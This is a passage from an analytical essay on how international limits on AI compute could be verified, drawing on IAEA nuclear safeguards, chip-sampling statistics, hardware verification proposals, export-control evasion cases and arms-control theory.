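The agency's database collects new material twice a day, software ranks each item by likely relevance, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting it. Krawec gives a version for AI a high rating because independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. Voluntary reporting needs the companies' agreement, although many already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks. The hardware list gets a low rating because no institution has the authority to demand one.

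These ratings measure how easily someone could start, and are a poor guide to how good the evidence would be. A government that was cheating could keep its project out of the news and voluntary reports. The hardware list would give inspectors something definite to check. Every data centre operator already needs to know what equipment it owns, so the obstacle to the list is political. More broadly, Krawec recommends comparing what states declare with what inspectors find and what the public record shows. A cheating state would then have to make its false declaration agree with all the other evidence, which is harder than just making the declaration.

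### What counts as a serious loss

Inspectors cannot check everything, so they need to know how large a loss they must detect and how quickly. The IAEA calls the amount a "significant quantity", meaning roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for waste in manufacture. It compares the time allowed for detection with the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The figures below come from the IAEA's glossary.

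| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metal: plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | The same | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one inside used fuel | The same | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the form of the metal that sustains a chain reaction. The agency estimated, according to Kelly's report, that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks on its nuclear sites. If all of it was at 60%, the stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

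The conversion times assume that the state has already built its secret workshops, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. Longer detection times may be acceptable where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. In practice, the goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July. A state that had prepared everything could convert the metal in a third of that time, so the goal gives useful warning only if the state still has preparations to finish.

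No treaty defines a significant quantity of AI chips, but one could be calculated from the formula for training compute. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP and chips of the same speed as before, the smallest forbidden run would need about 290,000 chip-days, which is 9,600 chips for a month or 800 chips for a year. The significant quantity therefore depends on how often inspectors visit. If they visit monthly, a run could finish between visits only with a very large diversion of chips, but if they visit yearly, diverting 800 chips out of 100,000 would be enough.

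The figure would also go out of date, so an AI inspectorate would have to revise its goals regularly. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous now as it was decades ago, but AI algorithms keep improving. Even at the slowest rate in Barnett's range, fewer than 270 chips could do next year what takes 800 this year.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a party declares N chips and d of them are missing or altered. Inspectors pick n chips at random. Each affected chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Call the highest chance of this that the inspectors will accept b. Solving for n gives, approximately,

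n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this formula for nuclear material and rounds the answer up. For 100,000 chips and b = 0.05, which means a 95% chance of finding at least one affected chip, it gives these numbers:

| Chips missing or altered | Chips to check |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about 30 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |

If each check takes ten minutes, 300 checks take 50 hours and 2,950 take about 490. Large diversions can therefore be detected in much less time than small ones. A sample of 300 would detect a diversion of 100 chips only about a quarter of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre if the affected share stays the same, so 300 checks would also be enough for a million chips with 10,000 affected.

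A 95% chance is stricter than the agency's usual practice. It commonly uses 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how much assurance it needs. Inspectors looking for 1,000 affected chips would check about 230 chips at 90%, but only 23 at 20%. A 20% chance can still deter a state that would lose a great deal if caught, especially if inspectors return often.

Inspectors can visit more often without checking many more chips in total. To detect 800 affected chips in a single yearly visit, they would check about 370 chips. To detect 9,600 in a monthly visit, they would check 32, or about 380 over the year. Monthly visits would also have about a 95% chance of catching a slow diversion of 800 chips by the end of the year, if the affected chips stayed missing or altered. They would give much earlier warning of a fast diversion, but they would require more travel and disrupt the operator more.

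The formula depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the sample is random. If the operator can steer inspectors towards certain racks, or learns the selection in time to prepare, the formula no longer applies. Inspectors would therefore have to draw the sample themselves, on arrival, from a list the operator had already submitted.

The formula also assumes that an inspector who picks an affected chip will recognise it. This is reasonable for an empty slot, but less so for a chip that looks normal but has a hidden change to its software or circuits. If a test detects only half of the altered chips, inspectors need about twice as many checks, or 600 instead of 300. If it detects none, no number of checks is enough. A test that wrongly flags one sound chip in a hundred would also produce about three false alarms in every 300 checks, and inspectors would have to resolve each one before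 accusing anybody.

### Six ways to observe computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what evidence inspectors could collect about chips in use. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and considers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Most of the team work at RAND, an American research institute.

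Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they reported, and that those models have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test. Inspectors must also account for all the computing at known data centres and establish that no hidden data centres exist. Baker and colleagues then propose six "layers" of verification.

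| Layer | What it observes | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside the chip | Traces of the chip's own activity | Secure designs that outsiders can examine, a way to confirm that real chips match them, and chipmakers willing to adopt them |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | Suitable taps, and software that can confirm a cluster ran only its declared work |
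| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and better methods of predicting a job's power use and spotting faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Little new technology, but protection from a hostile government |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Little new technology, but a way to tell who is lying |
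| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Agencies already do this |

The chip features could give the clearest view, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer, and operators might have to replace older chips. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

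Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. If each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a breach, all six would miss one breach in 64. But some layers could fail together. The network taps and the physical sensors would both rely on small "trusted clusters", groups of chips secured by both sides, to analyse the data, so a flaw in a trusted cluster could disable both layers at once. Similarly, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

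They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress. They call for pilot projects and for experts to attack the equipment before anyone relies on it. They also warn that the equipment could leak secrets or concentrate power, and suggest limiting its use to large-scale computing.

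### Devices in and around the chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a similar picture of the hardware. It sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale from ready to speculative. The ratings come from published research, and where sources disagreed, it used the more cautious one. Some mechanisms have different ratings for simple and advanced versions. The main ones for checking a declared site are these:

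| Readiness | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- |
| Ready now | Cloud companies' billing records, facility power meters, basic identification of training jobs, visits by inspectors |
| Near-term engineering | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations inside the chip, proof of how a model was trained, sealed-off computing that can report on itself |
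| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign electronically |

The methods for checking declared data centres that are ready to use mostly give general information or rely on the operator being honest. The more advanced methods, which a treaty between rivals would need most, are the least mature.

The difficulty of counting operations inside the chip shows why progress is slow. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power. But engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's built-in software, so their readings would be weak evidence if the owner wanted to deceive. A stronger design puts the AI chip and a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case, where the processor monitors all the data going in and out. Nobody has published how much this would slow the AI chip down. Another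 design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, but according to the taxonomy, it is doubtful that circuits so small could also resist a skilled attacker.

The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to spread them widely enough. That adds up to between five and a half and eight years, longer than the five that Harack and colleagues thought would probably be enough. Adding devices to existing chips might shorten this time somewhat, since the old chips would not have to wear out first.

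A well-equipped state laboratory can open and alter a single chip, but doing so to thousands would be too expensive. The taxonomy therefore recommends the IAEA's standard, under which tampering need not be impossible but should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. This standard works with random sampling, because the more chips a state altered, the more likely inspectors would be to find one. It works less well against a flaw introduced during design or manufacture, because every chip would have the same flaw and inspectors would have no sound chip for comparison.

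Inspectors face no technical barrier to visiting data centres, but the most demanding kind of audit would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and the destruction of sample chips to examine their circuits. The taxonomy cites a judgement that such an audit is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Enforcing a limit on training requires a way to tell whether chips are training a model or running one for customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually work on the same model and constantly exchange updates to its weights, so power use stays high and steady for weeks. Chips running a model for customers usually work in smaller groups, and demand rises and falls with the time of day.

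Software can look for these patterns in power use, network traffic and the activity of each chip's cores and memory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, programs trained on records from a university supercomputing centre identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That is accurate enough to guide inspectors but not to accuse anyone. If a site runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them training runs, and the program misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs. No one has systematically tested these programs against operators who try to disguise their work.

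Power use alone is weaker evidence, because climate models and molecular simulations can also keep a large machine busy for weeks. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

The distinction between training a model and running it is becoming less clear. When developers train a model on tasks with checkable answers, the model produces huge numbers of attempts and learns from the successful ones. Producing these attempts uses the same kind of computing as answering customers' questions. A model can also become more capable without further training if its operator gives it more computing time per question, and a treaty that monitored only training would miss that gain.

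Inspectors could get stronger evidence by checking the training run itself. In one method, called proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records which data the model saw in between. An inspector chooses some intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. By the same sampling formula, if a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100, repeating about 300 gives a 95% chance of choosing a false one and takes roughly 3% of the original run's computing. For a run that used 50,000 chips, that is still a lot of computing, and the inspectors would need a cluster that both sides trusted.

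This method is also unfinished, because researchers have not shown that it is secure against records or data prepared to defeat it. Baker and colleagues list better tests of this among the open problems. Even a perfect proof would cover only the declared run. To show that the same chips did nothing else, inspectors would have to add up the computing used by all the declared jobs and compare it with an estimate based on the site's power use, which has the uncertainty described earlier.

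### Checking that a model was evaluated

If a rule requires tests before release, inspectors need to know that the developer ran the agreed test and reported the real score, and that customers use the model it tested. Otherwise, a developer could test a harmless version and release a different one.

A file's hash can help inspectors check whether the model weights serving customers are the ones that were tested. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different one. The developer could give inspectors the hash of the tested weights without revealing the weights. Inspectors would then need evidence that the servers answering customers had loaded a file with the same hash.

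That evidence could come from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the chip's owner should be unable to read or alter. It can produce a signed report of what it ran, which a developer could in principle use to show that a named model received a given score on a named test, without revealing the weights. The H100 has such an area, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that this protection did not yet cover jobs spread across several GPUs, although Nvidia had indicated that it would add this. A frontier model needs several GPUs because a terabyte of weights is more than ten times the memory of one H100. Researchers have also broken the protection on earlier chips from other companies, partly by measuring small physical effects such as power use.

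Inspectors could instead take a sample of the answers that customers received, run the same questions through the tested model on a trusted cluster, and compare the results. A mismatch might mean that the company had switched models, but the same model can also give slightly different answers to the same question on different chips. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control these differences. Until those methods work reliably, inspectors would have to allow some mismatch, and a slightly altered model might pass.

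All these methods establish that a test took place, but not that the test was good or that the result reflects the model's full ability. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate problem. A state could prove beyond doubt that a model scored below an agreed limit, even if that limit was set at the wrong level.

### Evidence of purpose

With the right equipment, inspectors could learn how many chips a site has, how much computing those chips did, how much of it was training, and how the resulting models performed on agreed tests. They would seldom learn whether the work was military. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to a bank defending its network and to an army planning to attack one, and both might train it on the same public code. An engineer who simulates hot gas flowing over a metal surface may be designing a jet engine or a missile. Power meters and network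 taps would record much the same data for civilian and military work.

Computing time can go missing for many innocent reasons, including a broken meter, an unreported software fault or a customer who ran an unusual job, whereas missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium is alarming whatever the reason. An AI treaty could still treat a large amount of unexplained computing time as a breach, but inspectors would have to tolerate small amounts, and a small amount may be enough to adapt an existing model for a weapon.

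Training data can sometimes reveal a model's purpose. A set of labelled radar images of warships would be hard to explain as part of a civilian project. But showing inspectors the data could expose military secrets, and developers train general-purpose models on such a broad mixture of text that inspectors could infer little from it about how anyone will use them.

An engineer may know that a customer with an unremarkable name is really the air force, or that a team moved to a guarded floor after finishing a model. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can therefore supply evidence that the chips cannot. Baker and colleagues caution that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret weapons project that starts with a model already trained by a large civilian team needs only a small, carefully chosen staff to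 adapt it.

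## Finding hidden data centres, diverted chips and copied models

Inspectors could account for every chip in a party's declared data centres and still miss a data centre that the party had not declared. The IAEA missed a secret nuclear programme this way in Iraq, which had joined the NPT in 1969. Its inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and accounted for all the reactor fuel there. In other buildings on the same site, and at places the inspectors had never visited, thousands of Iraqis were secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb.

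### What inspectors missed in Iraq and Syria

Iraq's secret enrichment programme came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War in early 1991 and the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in it. A defector described the enrichment machines to American officials. In June, inspectors photographed trucks hurrying the machines away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The machines were calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium atoms. The United States had used calutrons to make the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so foreign analysts had not expected to find any. Inspectors searching for hidden AI could make a similar mistake if they looked only for the newest chips.

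More emerged in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had begun a crash effort to turn its declared reactor fuel into a single bomb. Inspectors had not learned this in four years in the country, even though they had the right to go anywhere.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved as a model text in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors who are already at a site can ask to enter any building there with two hours' notice. They can visit other places with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect samples that a laboratory checks for particles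 of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, and inspectors generally need a specific question to resolve before they can search away from declared places.

Syria had not accepted the protocol when it built a reactor at Dair Alzour, apparently with North Korean help. Israeli intelligence discovered the reactor, reportedly through photographs on a Syrian official's computer, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. The IAEA received evidence from the United States only in April 2008. By the time its inspectors reached the site in June, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

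An AI treaty could copy most of the protocol's powers. Parties would declare their chip factories and large orders of power equipment, and inspectors could enter an undeclared building at short notice. Wipe sampling has no equivalent, though, because a calculation leaves no residue like the uranium dust that can stay on a wall for years. If a state moved the chips out before inspectors arrived, the inspectors would find an empty hall and a power connection large enough to be suspicious.

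### Looking for undeclared compute

*Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, a 2026 article, describes how Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, maps American data centres by combining satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents. The map gives each site's cost, power output and owner. Satellite images don't identify owners, so the method depends on documents that a secretive government would not publish. The images also show only the outside of a building, and are less informative if the chips are in an old factory or underground.

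Even a hidden data centre needs a lot of electricity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. A cluster of 10,000 would therefore need about 14 megawatts, as much as a sizeable factory, and 500,000 would need about 700 megawatts, most of the output of a typical nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing will need less power in a few years. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which a thermal camera on a satellite may pick up. Investigators need either these images or records from the grid, and they also need to know what else is nearby, because other sites such as smelters use a great deal of power too. High power use is therefore a reason to investigate a site, but it doesn't prove that a data centre is there.

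Chip makers know whom they sold to, so investigators can start from a factory's output and ask each buyer where the chips are. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a case where power figures cast doubt on where the servers sold had ended up. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. Sales records become less useful with each resale, and they don't cover chips that a state makes for itself unless inspectors are in the factory.

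Even a country's total compute is hard to establish from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it in two ways, by adding up all the chips that China could have obtained and by working out how much compute its models need. Comparing two independent estimates is a sensible check, but if the total is still uncertain by 10%, nobody can use it to show that 1% is missing.

Human sources may matter more as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in a journal of the US Central Intelligence Agency, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but will also flood analysts with disinformation and noise. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among four ways to check developers, alongside human audits, software records and hardware. But a treaty can do little to protect an employee from his own government. After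 Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, Israel imprisoned him for 18 years.

Sources can also lie. An Iraqi with the code name Curveball invented mobile germ-weapon laboratories, which the United States described to the Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, American searchers found no such laboratories and no active nuclear programme. The outside world had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 and overestimated them in 2003. Assessments of hidden data centres could also be wrong in either direction, so inspectors with a right to visit would be useful for clearing innocent states as well as catching guilty ones.

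### How large a hidden project could be

The most developed estimate comes from Kokotajlo's team, as part of Plan A. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. The team estimated how much compute China could divert, starting a year before the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. They assumed that the United States carried out its own side competently. Their 80% range was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute.

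In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Several other figures differ mainly because they describe different things.

| Hidden compute, in H100-equivalents | Share of the world total | What the figure describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% | The team's 80% range |
| 1.5 million | about 0.75% | Its median estimate, before allowing for later detection |
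| 500,000 | about 0.25% | The covert project in the story itself |
| 3 million | 1.5% | What remains if both governments trace 98.5% of chips |

The last row comes from Astral Codex Ten, which explains that the two governments could use customer records to trace most of the chips outside the giant data centres. The 1.5% figure is slightly above the top of the team's range, so it is better read as a cautious round number than as the expected result.

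Even the smallest of these projects would be big by today's standards, with twice the largest number of GPUs that Barnett gives for training a frontier model. But in the scenario, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so declared researchers would have 200 times as much as the project in the story. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that even with 1.5% of the compute, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

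The project would also have to stay secret for all that time. If the other side has a chance q of discovering it in any one year, the project's chance of staying hidden for n years is (1 − q)^n. With a 10% chance of discovery each year, a project has about a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years, and with a 20% chance it has about 11%. Real chances would vary from year to year, but this compounding is why detection matters much more for a slow project than for a fast one. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the covert project in its scenario both stays hidden and advances fast enough at less than 10%. Today's lie detectors and monitoring tools can't make each side very confident that no hidden project exists, but the team expects that better ones would by 2040.

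A reader replied on the group's blog that China might gain from cheating even if its project never won, because the deal would meanwhile slow the United States down. The objection is fair, because a state deciding whether to cheat will compare the overall outcome with that of complying, and a hidden project could be worth having as insurance against the deal's collapse. The low chance of winning will deter a state from cheating only if it also expects to suffer some harm if caught.

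### If better algorithms replace chips

A ratio of 200 to 1 gives safety only while dangerous AI needs a lot of compute. Suppose that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g each year, and that the hidden project learns of every improvement. It could then do what the declared researchers of 2029 could do after t years, where

t = ln(200) / ln(g)

This takes about 13 years if g is 1.5, just under five years if g is 3 (the slowest rate in Barnett's range), and about 15 months if g is 60 (the fastest). The claim that a hidden project would need more than a decade therefore depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic progress is slow.

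Plan A tries to slow hidden projects by limiting the ideas that can leak to them. It lets AI improve mainly through added compute, since chips don't leak in the same way, and restricts work on dangerous algorithms. It also requires companies to publish their research, which works against this aim. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines a dispute over models that learn on the job, in which companies and non-profits all over the world notice the advance at once, and calls it "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

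Some critics expect researchers to find a learning method so efficient that modest hardware is enough for superhuman AI. They want to restrict the publication of AI research, as the US government has long done with some work on radar and nuclear weapons. Secrecy would slow the spread of ideas to small groups, but it would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. And if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would still learn the efficient method and could run it at sites the other wasn't monitoring. Defenders of the plan reply that most algorithmic gains depend on large amounts of compute, so a small project could neither find nor exploit them. Neither side has decisive evidence about how AI will develop.

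Cheaper hardware would cause the same problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, agreements of this type will become impossible once a dangerous AI can be trained on the kind of machine a university owns, because any state could hide a few scattered supercomputers. It expects this within a few decades. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thinks it could happen much sooner, through chips that compute with physical processes instead of digital arithmetic. He suggests that these chips might run today's largest models on about 20 watts if laboratory versions can be scaled up, which is far from certain.

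### Controlling the supply of chips

A state can hide only the chips it can get. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few can manufacture them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing would tell all of these companies to ship only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check that they did. A hidden project would then struggle even to replace chips that failed. Astral Codex Ten's defence of the chip rules explains that ordinary chips are a poor substitute, because communication delays between them and a shortage of memory make each one far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

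It also matters whether a state can gather its chips in one place. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that the decisive question was whether China could concentrate enough of them to let a single laboratory match the Americans. If so, 100,000 smuggled chips in one building are more worrying than the same number spread across a hundred cities, but they are also easier to find. This is less reassuring if developers learn to train efficiently across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assumed they would.

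The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the nearest precedent. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, seven supplier countries began meeting to agree on common export rules, and they drew up a list of equipment they would sell only under safeguards. It emerged in 1991 that Iraq had bought much dual-use machinery from Western firms, so the group added a second list for such goods in 1992. It now has 48 members, decides by consensus and has no inspectors. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around its controls and sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Some of the parts for Libya came from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member.

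The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, saying they could support military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons. The method may also depend on the trade breaking American rules but not Chinese ones. If China had promised in a treaty not to import the chips, its customs service might not have recorded them so openly.

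In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. She found purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and an importer with a complicated ownership structure that had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. Governments have been slow to close known gaps. In June 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, noted that companies that had used a loophole for Chinese subsidiaries abroad to buy chips without a licence could keep using them. It could not say how many chips were involved.

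The audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China, shows how uncertain a count can be. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request, Grunewald reports, the auditors found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies any smuggling. By the sampling formula for declared sites, a random check of ten chips would have had a 99% chance of revealing a gap of that size. Detecting such a gap requires no new technology, but it does require an inspector with the right to look, preferably one other than the company that sold the chips.

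Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Remote use is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company has its headquarters in China. Because chips can be used remotely, inspectors who know where every chip is may still not know which country is using it.

It is debatable how far this record applies to a treaty. American export controls work against the wishes of the Chinese government, whereas under a treaty both governments would enforce the same rules, with auditors in the factories. But a party that meant to cheat would enforce them only for show. Faisal (2026), in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*, relays a New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies acquire restricted chips. Grunewald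 cites reports that one broker helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. If each matched an H100, they would amount to 0.12% of the 2029 compute in Plan A, slightly more than the team's lowest estimate for a hidden project.

### Copies leave no gap

Supply control works for chips because a factory has to make each one, but copying a model requires no manufacturing. Inspectors can find the loss if a thief takes eight kilograms of plutonium, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a check of the company's files shows nothing wrong. Investigators have to catch the transfer as it happens or recognise the model later from its answers.

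Stealing a model looks feasible for a capable state. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report warning that attackers could steal or spy on closely guarded models in leading AI data centres. The researchers told TIME that sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable too.

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. Plan A would make the limit so low that sending out a model's weights would take decades. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take about ten years at 25 kilobits per second, compared with a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. However, 25 kilobits per second is only about one page of text each second. This might suit a closed research site, but a data centre with millions of customers has to send out far more, and its guards would need some way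 to tell answers from pieces of the model. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, so the plan would have guards search people as they leave.

A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability without touching its weights, by training a weaker model on its answers, a method called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly with its own models in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples to improve several smaller ones. If each example were a thousand words long, the set would take up about five gigabytes, roughly one two-hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte model. The answers leave the data centre as part of the normal service to customers. A company can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but a customer can avoid standing out by spreading its questions over many accounts and a long period. The copy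 is imperfect because the weaker model learns only what the questions bring out.

Distillation already has military uses. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI procurement documents that China's armed forces published over three years. It found that they were buying American chips, as well as models that developers had trained on such chips or distilled from American models. This is unusually direct evidence that civilian AI products reach an army, but it came from public tenders, which a state could stop publishing. Inspectors in the data centre where an American company trained the original model would not have detected the copying.

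A terrorist group doesn't have to steal an open-weight model to retrain it, and the developer will never learn that it has done so. Running a one-terabyte model takes about 13 H100s' worth of memory. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty deliberately exempts clusters of up to 16, so it would not cover a group running such a model. Lowering the limit would cover huge numbers of ordinary users, and the group could still rent the chips for a few days or use a smaller model.

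The search for hidden data centres is aimed at states, because they need large numbers of chips to train a new model. Against small groups, oversight is most useful before a model is released, when its developer can still test it, guard its weights or decide not to publish them. Once the weights are public, a group still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to turn the model's advice into a weapon. Governments would then have to make these harder to obtain, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.

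## Inspecting without exposing military secrets

Inspectors who count chips, tap networks or enter undeclared buildings would often come close to military computers. A government might keep them out because it is cheating or because it has other secrets to protect, and the refusal looks the same in both cases.

### Why no level of openness may work

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom limit their weapons together, when doing so could keep the same balance of power and save a great deal of money. A state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect it, so the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, explains little unless something also stops states from opening up.

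Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. But inspectors also see other things, such as a base's defences or a shortage of shells, and their government could use this knowledge to attack or to arm more effectively. The security requirement is that inspections must reveal so little that the inspecting state would still rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If proving compliance takes more openness than security allows, no deal is possible, even though both sides would gain from one.

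They express the transparency requirement as an inequality. Leaving out their discount for future gains, a state has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which a cheat loses if the monitors catch it or if it succeeds, because the new weapon soon becomes known. G is what the weapon is worth compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. Take S as 10, G as 30 and k as 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success, monitors need to catch only about 11% of unfinished efforts. At 20%, they need to catch about 38%. If the most revealing inspection that the state could safely allow catches 25%, the deal fails.

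Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, two rivals could always strike a deal, however decisive the weapon. A decisive advantage only raises the standard of inspection required, and the deal fails because the inspection exposes other secrets. Sceptics of AI oversight often argue instead that such an advantage would by itself rule out agreement. An appendix shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm. But the model assumes that monitors never accuse an honest state. A few false alarms would change little, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, and current methods for classifying computing jobs produce many.

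Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed his weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior officials in Washington took Iraq's obstruction of the inspections as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

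Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces partly because its own stocks had run dangerously low. If France found out, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to help against Germany.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how often this problem caused talks to fail. Governments can also change their minds about how dangerous an inspection is, as the history of the INF Treaty shows. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. It later proposed a narrower scheme with a sensor at a single missile factory. The Soviet leadership came to suspect that its generals were mostly hiding their own incompetence. The treaty therefore needed a political change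 in Moscow as well as a better instrument.

### Data centres with two kinds of customer

Coe and Vaynman argue that the danger an inspection poses to a state depends on what other secrets are kept in the same place. A military site in a closed state has many more of them than a civilian plant in a country with a free press.

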